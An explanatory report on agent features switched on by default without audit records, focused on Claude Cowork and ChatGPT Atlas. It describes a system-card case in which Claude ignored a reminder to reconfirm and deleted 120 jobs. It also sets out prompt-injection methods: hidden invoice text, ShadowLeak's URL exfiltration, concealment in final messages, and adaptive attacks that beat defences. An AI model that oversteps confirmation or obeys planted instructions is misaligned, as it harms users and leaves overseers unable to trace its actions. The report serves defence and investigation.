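# AI agent features switched on by default without audit logs

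## Agents, untrusted content and the kinds of record

An AI agent is an AI assistant that can take actions through tools, such as reading files, browsing the web or sending messages. Vendors have released some agent features to business customers switched on by default, so an organization's members can use them unless an administrator turns them off. In some of these cases, the agent's activity was missing from the customer's audit log, which is a record of who did what and when, kept for accountability and outside the control of the people and programs it describes.

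Suppose a company's accounts clerk asks an AI assistant to work through a folder of supplier invoices, enter the amounts in a spreadsheet and email any supplier whose figures don't add up. One invoice contains a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant to find the file of customer bank details and email it to an outside address. The assistant sends the file, finishes the spreadsheet and reports that the invoices are done. Weeks later, a fraudster uses the bank details. The company now needs to know which files the assistant opened, what it sent and where, and whether the instruction came from the clerk or the invoice. The clerk saw only the finished spreadsheet, so the company has to rely on whatever records it was already keeping when the clerk made the request.

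### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software around the model to carry out actions. The software sends the model the person's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured passage that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool call.

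*Retrieve session transcripts*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation for its Claude assistant, gives an example in which a user asks for a repair to a failing software test. The model outputs a statement that it will read the test file first, then a call to a tool named Read with the file's path as the input. The next message contains the file's text. The model then outputs a report that the test relied on an out-of-date expiry time, which it has corrected. Longer tasks repeat the cycle. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, one prompt may set off several model calls and tool runs, and a single request about a folder of forty invoices could produce dozens of tool calls. Anthropic attaches a common identifier to the resulting events so that a reader can trace them to the prompt.

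Every message in the example has the role of either user or assistant. The message that returns the file's contents has the user role, as does the person's typed request. A tag marks the contents as a tool result, but the model receives the request, tag and file as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). As the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. An ordinary mail program displays a message without carrying out the sentences in it. A language model is useful because it follows instructions in plain language, so it may also follow the hidden line in the invoice.

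### Prompt injection and what makes it dangerous

Untrusted content is material the assistant reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written, such as a web page, an incoming email or a shared file. Content can be untrusted without being malicious. Nearly all supplier invoices are harmless, for example, but they are untrusted because the company receiving them did not write them and cannot vouch for every line.

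Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions placed in the text an assistant reads make it act against its user's wishes. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into producing something its vendor forbids. In the invoice case, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account with the company or the vendor. Some writers also apply the term to instructions that an attacker types straight into an assistant. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in untrusted content, is the kind that matters for an organization's agents.

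The attack does not always succeed. A model can respond differently to the same text from one run to the next, and developers can make the attack less likely to succeed by putting warnings in their own instructions to the model. But Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

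How much harm a successful injection does depends on what the agent can reach. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes data theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The clerk's assistant has all three, since it can read the company's folders, open suppliers' files and send email. A tool that requests a web page, loads an image or offers a link to click can also send out stolen text inside the web address. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the route the data takes out, which stops the data from leaving but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. Customers who connect tools of their own choosing can open a new route that the vendor has not blocked.

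Meta built its rule on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from any real inbox, or requiring a person to approve each draft to an unfamiliar recipient.

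Property C is wider than the third part of Willison's trifecta because it also covers changes of state. Suppose the hidden text had told the clerk's assistant to replace a supplier's account number in the payment system. The next payment would go to the wrong account, but the trifecta would not describe the attack because no data would leave the company. Meta acknowledges the rule's limits. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and an injected instruction can still put false information into an answer when the agent has only two of the properties.

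### Five records that are easy to confuse

The company in the invoice case might look in the audit log, telemetry, a session transcript, a data export and the clerk's own chat history. These records differ in who can read them, who can delete them, and whether they hold metadata (that an event happened, when and by whom) or content (the text or data involved). Anthropic's business plans, Team and Enterprise, provide an example of each kind of record.

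Anthropic writes the audit log on its own systems and offers it only on the Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, Owners and Primary Owners can export the last 180 days of entries. Each entry gives the time, the event and, where available, the actor, the item affected, the network address and the device. The listed events include sign-ins, file uploads and the creation or deletion of a conversation, but not tool calls. The export identifies a chat by a code and omits its title and text. The log could show the clerk's company that the clerk signed in and started a conversation, but little about what the assistant then did.

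Customers can also retrieve audit events through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a business customer's own software collect activity records and content. OpenAI has a separate API with the same name. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for companies deploying Claude, explains that the copies in its API last six years whatever retention period the customer sets. Customers can use the API to delete chats, files, project documents and projects, but not activity records. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that processes Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can appear under that user's name. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized.

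Telemetry is a stream of operating events that software sends to a collector for monitoring. Many products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such events. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, the exporter normally runs there too and sends events over that computer's connection. The events cover prompts, model responses, tool results, permission decisions and errors. Current versions send only metadata unless the company changes a setting on each device. But Anthropic counts the user's email address and the paths of connected folders as metadata. The company runs the collector, so it decides who reads the events and when to delete them. Telemetry may be incomplete, and whoever controls its settings can switch it off. In the invoice case, it might show that an email tool ran at 10:42 and succeeded, but not what the email contained.

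A session transcript, the stored prompts, responses and tool calls of one assistant session, comes closest to answering the company's question. For sessions on employees' computers, Anthropic assembles the transcript on its own servers from the requests that reach the model, if the customer has enabled the Compliance API. Anyone with an access key that permits reading user data can read it. The transcript includes the text that tools returned, so the hidden line in the invoice could appear in it, just before the call that sent the bank details. It does not show what happened on the computer. If the agent started a program that contacted an outside server, the transcript would contain only the command and any output returned to the model.

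The assistant's summary is weaker evidence than the tool calls. In Anthropic's example of the failing test, the assistant reports a correction in its last message, but the only tool call shown reads the file. The example is probably abridged, but an investigator with a real transcript would want to find the call that made the change.

Who can delete a transcript depends on the product. Nobody can delete sessions on employees' computers through the Compliance API, and Anthropic keeps them for six years unless the customer has set its own retention period. When a member deletes an ordinary chat, its messages and attached files are deleted too, and the API returns only a dated stub without a name or text, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. A key holder with a separate deletion permission can erase the chat without leaving a stub.

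A data export is a copy of the organization's conversations and user data that the vendor assembles on request. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, only the Primary Owner can request one, and the download link lasts 24 hours. The organization can then keep or destroy the downloaded copy. An export made after an incident omits anything that members or the retention settings have deleted by then.

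The chat history in the product is for the user's convenience, and the user can delete any conversation from it. Deleted chats disappear from the history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*. Incognito chats never appear in the history, but Anthropic includes them in data exports and the Compliance API. Cowork at first stored its history on users' computers, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that its activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports.

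### Administrators and default settings

On a business plan, the organization decides which features its members can use. Anthropic has four standard roles. Users can chat and work in projects, and Admins can also invite and remove members. Only Owners and the Primary Owner can enable capabilities and connections to other services or, on the Enterprise plan, request audit logs and set retention periods. Only the Primary Owner, a role held by one person, can request a data export and, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* specifies, turn the Compliance API on or off. The administrator who controls an agent feature is therefore an Owner or the Primary Owner, and Admins cannot see the Compliance API page. In ChatGPT Enterprise, workspace owners set a default role for everyone and can give custom roles to particular people or groups. OpenAI advises them to revisit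 the settings regularly because new functions may appear.

A feature that is on by default reaches members without the administrator choosing to enable it. One example is Google's Workspace Intelligence, which began rolling out on April 22, 2026. According to a copy of Google's notice published by Devicebase, administrators can disable access to certain data sources for all or part of the domain, but individual users have no setting.

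A feature that is off by default has the same switch, but it stays off until the administrator turns it on. OpenAI launched its workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. If a feature is available on request, the administrator has no switch and must ask the vendor for it. Customers of Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers, get the Compliance API by asking the sales team.

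The records have their own default settings, separate from the agent's. Cowork's telemetry sends nothing until an administrator enters a collector's address, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The Compliance API's activity records generally begin when the Primary Owner first enables it, and Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity. Anthropic therefore tells customers to set up recording before members get access. If the clerk's company enabled the Compliance API the day after the invoices were done, the API would have no transcript of that session.

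## Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Atlas: what was switched on and what was recorded

Enabling the Compliance API early would not have helped the clerk's company in March 2026, because the API did not cover Cowork. Anthropic had switched Cowork on for Team and Enterprise customers during a research preview (a trial release of an unfinished product) and had told them in a support article which records omitted it. Anthropic has since added Cowork to one of those records for Enterprise customers and switched on more of the agent's abilities by default. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, was also on by default for one business plan and had no compliance logs.

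### Cowork as a research preview

Anthropic first offered Cowork on January 12, 2026, to subscribers to Max, a plan for individuals. Cowork ran on the user's Mac inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs apart from the real one, but had direct access to local files. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) don't give the date it became available on the business plans. Enterprise seats included Cowork by February 12, and on February 24 Anthropic released administrator controls for plugins, bundles of added tools and instructions. From February 25 users could schedule recurring tasks, so the agent could start some work without a person typing a request each time.

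In a support article for Team and Enterprise customers, which the Internet Archive saved on March 27, Anthropic stated that Cowork would be on by default and that an Owner could turn it off. The switch covered the whole organization, and a company that wanted Cowork for only one department had to contact Anthropic. But Owners could control plugins individually, by hiding them or installing them for everyone.

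The audit log, the Compliance API and data exports all omitted Cowork, so Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails for compliance not to enable it for "regulated workloads", meaning work subject to legal rules such as those on privacy or record-keeping. But Cowork was already on, so a bank that wanted to follow this advice had to turn it off for everyone or rely on its staff to keep regulated work out of it.

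The company could still look for evidence in the conversation history on each user's computer, though administrators could not manage or export that history centrally. Owners could also use OpenTelemetry to track usage, costs and tool activity, but Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging for compliance. In the invoice case, the company would have had to examine the clerk's computer and any telemetry an Owner had arranged to collect beforehand.

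In the same article, Anthropic warned about prompt injection. It wrote that Cowork had "unique risks" because it acts as an agent and has internet access, and that the risk of an attack was "non-zero" despite model training and classifiers (programs that screen content for signs of attack). Anthropic asked users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork, watch for suspicious actions, limit web access to trusted sources and report anything suspicious. Administrators could restrict Cowork's network access, but this did not affect web search, which they had to turn off separately.

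### The Compliance API in August 2026

Anthropic ended Cowork's preview on April 9 and made it generally available on macOS and Windows. Enterprise administrators could now sort members into groups and turn Cowork on for only some groups, while Team customers kept the single switch. That day's release note lists these access controls and a way to manage spending, but no new record of Cowork's activity.

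In July, Anthropic began to offer Cowork on the web and on phones, starting with the Max plan, and ran those sessions on its own servers rather than on the employee's computer. These sessions continue after the user closes the laptop, and scheduled tasks can run when none of the user's devices is online. Anthropic saves the session and its files to the user's account.

By August 11 Anthropic had extended the Compliance API to Cowork sessions on desktop, web and mobile, as a beta for Enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the API returns one transcript per session, tied to a verified user. Anthropic wrote that the extension "closes a gap", since these sessions now appear alongside ordinary chats. Customers who already used the API could retrieve the transcripts with their existing key. The extension also covered Claude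 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the terminal and the desktop app.

The beta excluded sessions run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some companies choose that route to control which provider handles the model's requests. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for security staff, warns that a company running Cowork this way has no access to the Compliance API.

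The date the beta ended is less certain. Harmonic Security dates general availability to August 26, and Anthropic still labelled the Cowork content a beta on August 25. Harmonic sells a product that uses the API, so it has reason to follow such changes, but Anthropic's release notes through early November do not confirm the date. By late November, Anthropic described the coverage without a beta label.

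Anthropic has not documented a similar extension of the audit log. As of September 7, its list of recorded events had 35 entries, none of which mentioned Cowork. The newest two, for the start and completion of a data export, date from July 15, 2025, about six months before Cowork's release, so the list may be out of date. But Harmonic Security also reports that the exported log has no Cowork event types.

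### The change in browser defaults

Cowork can use the web through two browsers. Claude in Chrome is an extension that works in the employee's own Chrome browser, with the accounts they are already signed in to. The built-in browser is part of the Claude desktop app and starts without the employee's logins. Anthropic announced the extension's general availability and the built-in browser's launch on August 26, 2026.

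Both browsers were on by default for Team. On Enterprise, administrators could turn on the built-in browser from that day, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. Anthropic's administrator guide from the same date listed both browsers as off by default on Enterprise. Anthropic advised Owners to review the remaining risks, including prompt injection, before enabling the extension. It also recommended starting with a restrictive list of permitted sites and described how to run a pilot with a few users.

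Anthropic reversed the Enterprise default within weeks. By October 5, both browsers were on by default unless the customer had already turned them off, according to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*. Harmonic Security's guide, updated on September 14, less than three weeks after the launch, dates the change to September 10. Anthropic's release note for September 10 covers a reporting feature and does not mention the browsers. In August, Anthropic had told Enterprise customers in its administrators' guide to enable the extension when they were ready. By November 1, the guide listed both browsers as on by default.

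The exception for customers who had already turned the browsers off may not have protected everyone who wanted them off. An Owner who read the August guide and wanted the browsers off had no setting to change, because both were already off. On a plain reading of Anthropic's wording, the later change would have switched both browsers on for that organization. Anthropic did not announce the change in its release notes, though it may have written to Owners directly. Harmonic advises Enterprise customers to check the switches themselves.

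The change matters more for the built-in browser because employees who have the desktop app can use it without installing anything else. The extension must first be installed in Chrome, and Anthropic says most Enterprise customers already manage which extensions their employees can add.

Anthropic also turns on cookie import by default for Team and Enterprise. This lets employees copy cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a website, into the built-in browser from another browser on the same computer. The import excludes banking, email and single sign-on sites (which open many services with one login) unless the employee includes them. If an Owner later turns the import off, cookies already copied remain until they expire or the employee clears them. The Compliance API records changes to this setting, but the audit log export has no separate event for these changes.

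Both browsers have the same safeguards. Claude asks for permission before acting on a new site, a blocklist excludes high-risk sites, and automated checks run on every action. Owners can also list sites to allow or block. According to Harmonic Security, Anthropic has narrowed the categories it blocks by default to adult content and known pirated sites, so Claude now asks for permission on banking and investment sites. An organization's network restrictions for Cowork do not apply to Claude in Chrome, web search or the tool that fetches web pages. When it launched the built-in browser, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards reduce the risk of prompt injection but cannot eliminate it.

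Browser sessions can also leave evidence outside the customer's own records. The automated checks can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. To a website's operator, the agent's visits look like traffic from the employee's computer, even when the employee directs the session from a phone, so the site's logs alone might not show whether the employee or the agent visited a page.

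### Team and Enterprise in late November 2026

The table applies to organizations that have not enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. For organizations that have enabled them, Cowork, both browsers and cookie import are off by default. The table also assumes that chat and Cowork are separate options. Anthropic has been merging the two for individual subscribers since September, but business customers get the merged version only if their organization has turned it on.

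| Feature or record | Team | Enterprise | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | On for all members | On; Owners can restrict it to groups | An Owner, to turn it off |
| Cloud sessions | On | Off | An Owner, to turn them off on Team or on for Enterprise |
| Built-in browser | On | On unless already turned off | An Owner, to turn it off |
| Claude in Chrome | On; needs the extension | On unless already turned off; needs the extension | An Owner, to turn it off |
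| Automatic approval | Available; becoming the starting mode for new tasks | Available; new tasks start with manual approval, except in the Chrome side panel | An Owner, to remove the mode or change the starting mode |
| Audit log | Not offered | Offered; the published list names no Cowork event | Nobody, to start it; an Owner, to export it |
| Compliance API | Not offered | Includes Cowork sessions | The Primary Owner, to turn it on |
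| OpenTelemetry | Offered; does not replace audit logging | Offered; does not replace audit logging | An Owner, to set up a collector |
| Data export | Cowork coverage unclear | Cowork coverage unclear | The Primary Owner, to request one |

In automatic approval mode, a classifier rather than a person makes the last check on the agent's actions, according to Harmonic Security. Members can switch modes during any session unless an Owner has removed automatic approval. Anthropic is making automatic approval the default on the Team plan, but members who have already chosen a mode will keep it.

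A separate setting governs connectors, which let Claude work in other services such as email. By default, members must give approval in each task before Claude uses a tool that can change something in a connected service, and they cannot save an approval for all future tasks. Enterprise administrators cannot loosen this rule with a custom role. In the invoice case, the clerk would probably see a request before the assistant first sent an email. The request would look normal because the clerk had asked the assistant to write to suppliers, and approving those messages might also approve the one to the attacker.

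A Team organization therefore still has Cowork on without the audit log or the Compliance API. Anthropic offers the API to Enterprise and Claude Platform customers, according to its *Access the Compliance API*, so an Owner on the Team plan cannot turn it on. Cloud sessions and both browsers are also on. An Enterprise customer that has never changed its Cowork settings has cloud sessions off, but both browsers are on unless someone turned them off earlier.

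Team customers can send telemetry to a SIEM, the system a security team uses to collect and search logs. A company can also run its endpoint detection sensor, software that looks for signs of attack, inside the Cowork virtual machine on employees' computers. Anthropic offers this as a beta on macOS and Windows, and it does not cover cloud sessions. If the clerk's company had set up neither, it would have to start by checking the clerk's computer for a local session or the clerk's Claude account for a cloud session.

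Data exports might fill part of the gap, but it is unclear whether they currently include Cowork. Anthropic stated in an article in March that they did not. The late-November version of that article no longer mentions exports, which doesn't show that they now include Cowork. Cloud sessions may be more likely to be included than local ones, because Anthropic saves them to the member's account, while the history of local sessions stays on the computer. A Team customer could check by running a harmless task in each type of session and having its Primary Owner request an export.

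If an Enterprise customer's account is linked to a parent organization, only the parent's Primary Owner can turn on the Compliance API, and the setting then applies to every linked organization. Other Owners can create API keys limited to their own organization. Customers that manage their own encryption keys cannot use the audit log's export button, so they have to retrieve its events through the API.

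Some of Claude's other abilities work only if the customer turns them on. Computer use, in which Claude operates applications on the user's screen, does not work in tasks started with the Cowork option on either business plan, but it works in the merged version of Claude once an Owner turns it on. The tools that let Claude send email and change files through Microsoft 365 work only after the customer's Microsoft administrator consents and a second administrator enables them. A link to the password manager 1Password is off by default. Harmonic reports one exception. On September 10, it found Dispatch, a feature for assigning Cowork tasks from a phone, on a Team plan, although Anthropic documented it only for individual plans and described no administrator switch for it.

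### ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas ran on Macs with Apple's own processors and included an agent mode, in which ChatGPT could carry out tasks in the browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, in late July 2026 Atlas was available by default in all ChatGPT Business workspaces but off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. Enterprise employees could not sign in with their company credentials until a workspace owner enabled Atlas, and the owner could then limit access by role. Enterprise administrators could turn off agent mode, but only for Atlas and the rest of ChatGPT together.

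OpenAI disclosed that Atlas produced no Compliance API logs and did not connect to SIEM systems or eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to find evidence. Browsing data, agent activity and stored browser memories might fall outside the customer's retention and deletion rules. OpenAI's security attestations, the outside assessments that customers often ask for, did not cover Atlas. Individual users could clear their own browsing data.

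OpenAI told customers not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data (data from live systems), and to treat Atlas as out of scope if they needed any of the missing controls. This went further than Anthropic's March warning about regulated workloads. But Anthropic gave customers a telemetry stream for Cowork, while OpenAI's article mentioned nothing similar for Atlas.

OpenAI recommended that customers trying Atlas use a small pilot group with non-sensitive test data and no production credentials, and consult their legal, security and procurement staff before access began. Enterprise customers could do this before turning Atlas on, but Business customers' employees already had access. OpenAI did not give Business customers separate instructions for switching Atlas off, though it noted that role settings could control access.

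Atlas did not produce compliance logs, and Business customers could not have accessed them if it had. OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which includes its Compliance API, is available only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* as of late November. As on Anthropic's Team plan, the agent was on by default for Business customers, but the vendor's compliance records were available only on other plans. Cowork, unlike Atlas, was also on by default for Enterprise customers.

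### The browsers that replaced Atlas

OpenAI had already decided to close Atlas when it listed these terms in late July. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026, as the date the browser would stop working. Some of its functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and others to a Chrome extension. The Next Web (2026) reported that the desktop app's built-in browser could log into accounts and download files, and that a separate cloud browser would run tasks on OpenAI's servers.

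The Atlas default and lack of logs no longer applied by December, because OpenAI had stopped offering the product. Enterprise customers have more control over its replacements. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, administrators of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can set policies on the in-app browser and the agent's use of websites and desktop applications, either for the whole workspace or for selected groups. Owners can also grant access to local and cloud tasks separately, by role, according to *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*. Tasks that start in response to an event are off by default, but the guide does not specify a default for ordinary local and cloud tasks.

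Enterprise customers can retrieve conversation messages and audit, authentication and app logs through the Compliance Platform. OpenAI also records changes to the Codex policies in the workspace's audit log, so a customer could find out who allowed the agent to use websites. The compliance documentation does not mention the pages the agent visits or the forms it submits. An Enterprise customer would have to ask OpenAI or run a test to learn whether the log includes those actions. Business customers still have no access to the platform.

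## How untrusted content steers an assistant and what traces remain

A company without a vendor record of an agent's session may still find evidence in its mail system, network logs and employees' computers. How much it finds depends on the step of the attack and where the agent runs. In the invoice case, each system could have recorded a different part of the attack.

### From the planted line to the stolen file

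An attacker writes an instruction for the assistant into an invoice and emails it to a company. The mail system records the sender, the time and the attachment, as it does for every other invoice. When a clerk saves the invoice to a shared folder, the file service may log an upload from the clerk's account. Neither entry shows that the invoice contains an instruction. The company can find the instruction in the invoice itself, if nobody has deleted or replaced the file by the time it investigates.

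The clerk then asks the assistant to work through the folder, and the assistant opens the invoice. A session transcript would include the invoice's text, with the hidden line. The file service might log only that the clerk's account read the file. If the agent runs on the clerk's computer, security software there could record which program opened it. The company's network equipment would probably record only an encrypted connection to the AI vendor. A harmless invoice would leave the same traces, apart from the text in the transcript.

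Next, the model treats the hidden line as a request. This happens inside the model's computation, so the mail system, the network and the clerk's computer have nothing to record. A transcript would show the tool call after the hidden line, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that the line caused it. The vendor may also have detected the attack. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that screen the text tools return. When a probe finds a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the text with suspicion. A dated record of the warning would help an investigator, but the announcement does not mention giving customers one.

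The assistant now finds the file of bank details, reads it and attaches it to an email, all with the clerk's permissions. The file service may log another read by the clerk's account, and the email service may log a message from the clerk's address. If the agent works through the clerk's browser, a website's log would also record the agent's actions as the clerk's.

When the data leaves by email, the email service's log can show the outside recipient's address and the time. Without a transcript, this is probably the company's best evidence. An attacker could instead have the agent put the data inside a web address and request it. If the request comes from the clerk's computer, the company's network log might contain the site's name, but it can contain the full web address only if the company decrypts its employees' web traffic. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the request never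 crosses the company's network.

Finally, the assistant reports that the invoices are done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this concealment in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In nearly all the scenarios of a public attack competition, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent's last message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing message leads it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data has left the company. Most agent products let users open a list of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these lists too long and complex for people to check effectively.

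### One account, three explanations

The company finds the email in its log under the clerk's name. The clerk may have wanted the file sent, the model may have made an error, or an outsider may have planted an instruction. The email service received a valid request from an authorized account in all three cases.

| What happened | Email service's log | Session transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk wanted the file sent | Message and attachment from the clerk's account | The request appears in the clerk's own message |
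| The model made an error | The same entry | No request to send the file appears |
| An outsider planted an instruction | The same entry | The request appears in the invoice's text |

Some services also log which application connected to the account. Such a log could show that the assistant sent the email, not the clerk, but it would not show why.

Model errors are a realistic explanation for harmful actions. In one test transcript from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, a user had asked Claude to clean up a batch of jobs on a computer system. When the session resumed, Claude received an automatic reminder to get fresh confirmation before deleting anything. It reasoned that the earlier request was confirmation enough and deleted all 120 jobs, with no attacker involved. Anthropic found that Opus 5 took reckless actions much less often than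 earlier models, but a company whose jobs had disappeared would still need to rule out model error.

Claude did not discuss its decision to delete with the user and explained it only in its private reasoning. Without that reasoning, a transcript would contain only a request to clean up, a reminder to ask again and a deletion. An investigator could tell that the model had ignored the reminder but would have to guess why.

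A transcript may also not show who wrote an instruction. A dishonest clerk could add a hidden instruction to an invoice, let the assistant send the file and blame the supplier. The transcript would look the same after an outside attack, so the company would need a record of where the invoice came from to tell the two apart.

The company's response depends on why the file was sent. After an outside attack, it would look for other messages from the same sender and check whether other employees' assistants had read them. After a model error, it might reduce the agent's permissions and report the fault to the vendor. If the clerk sent the file deliberately, it would start a disciplinary process. Without the assistant's record, an innocent clerk could do little more than deny sending the file.

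Giving the assistant the same invoice again would not show whether it ignored the hidden line the first time, because an attack that worked once can fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition and found that many did not work reliably, even against the model each had originally fooled.

### ShadowLeak

In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated an attack that left the customer with even less evidence. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes reports, when the user had connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), the attacker only had to send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent read the email, collected private details from other messages and sent them to the attacker in a web address.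 The user didn't have to open the email or click a link. The attack worked in roughly half of the researchers' runs at first and more often after they refined it.

The agent made the web request from OpenAI's servers, so the company's firewall and the employee's computer had nothing to record, and a list of permitted websites on the company's network would not have stopped it. Radware contrasts this with EchoLeak, an earlier attack in which software on the user's side made the request through a Microsoft Teams address that the organization trusted. A network log could have contained that request, though it would have looked like ordinary traffic.

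Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, said that victims had no forensic evidence. This applies to the boundary of their own networks. The planted email would have stayed in the mailbox unless somebody deleted it, and the mail provider might have logged the agent's access. But the victim would have had to find that email among thousands, and an access log would not show where the details went. Only a record from OpenAI's side could have connected the email to the outgoing request.

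ShadowLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Radware reported no real victims. Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI notified the company of the fix on September 3, according to a September 18 press release from Radware (2025). That same month, one of the researchers reported a bypass, which OpenAI fixed in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

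Check Point Research, part of another security company, later demonstrated a theft in which the data moved between accounts inside OpenAI's systems. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, ChatGPT passed a user's Gmail data to the attacker's session while answering the user's question normally. OpenAI has closed that route too. The same visibility problem applies to any agent that runs on its vendor's servers, including Cowork in cloud sessions.

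### How often the attack works

Anthropic published its latest test results in August 2026, when it released Claude in Chrome to all paid plans. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, supplied the attacks. Before Anthropic added any safeguards, the attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, a Claude model from 2025, and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. These rates exclude attacks that never reached the model, since Claude sometimes completes a task without opening the page that contains the attacker's instruction.

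Anthropic then tested its own newer models with the probes and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic rated all the remaining successes low in severity, but its announcement does not describe them or give the number of attempts. Without that number, the zeros are hard to interpret, because a safeguard that fails against 1% of attacks would still have about a 37% chance of stopping 100 independent attacks in a row.

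A success rate also depends on the attacks in the test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of the time. When the same model, with the best safeguards from that November, was tested against the stronger attacks of August 2026, 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the attacks and how much the model reasoned before acting, so the stronger attacks may not account for the whole increase. But a customer who took 1.4% as the chance that an attack would succeed would have been too optimistic.

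How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1%.

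The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe gives a partly independent comparison. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers, including Anthropic, and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

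Newer models do better on Gray Swan's tests. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude's browser extension was among the targets.

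### Attackers who adapt

A defence can perform well against a fixed list of attacks and fail when attackers study it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attackers repeatedly wrote a text, observed the model's response, scored it and used the score to write a better text. Some attackers were programs, and more than 500 people took part in a separate competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

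One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model still attends to it. Fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 95%. One of their successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's. Repeating the request did not stop this attack, because the model carried out the attacker's task while trying to fulfil that request.

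Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately and gave their attackers large computing budgets. They did not test Anthropic's 2026 combination of a trained model, probes and a classifier. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether its red-teamers could rework their attacks after those safeguards blocked them. If they could not, the 0% result applies to known attacks, and an attacker who adapts might do better.

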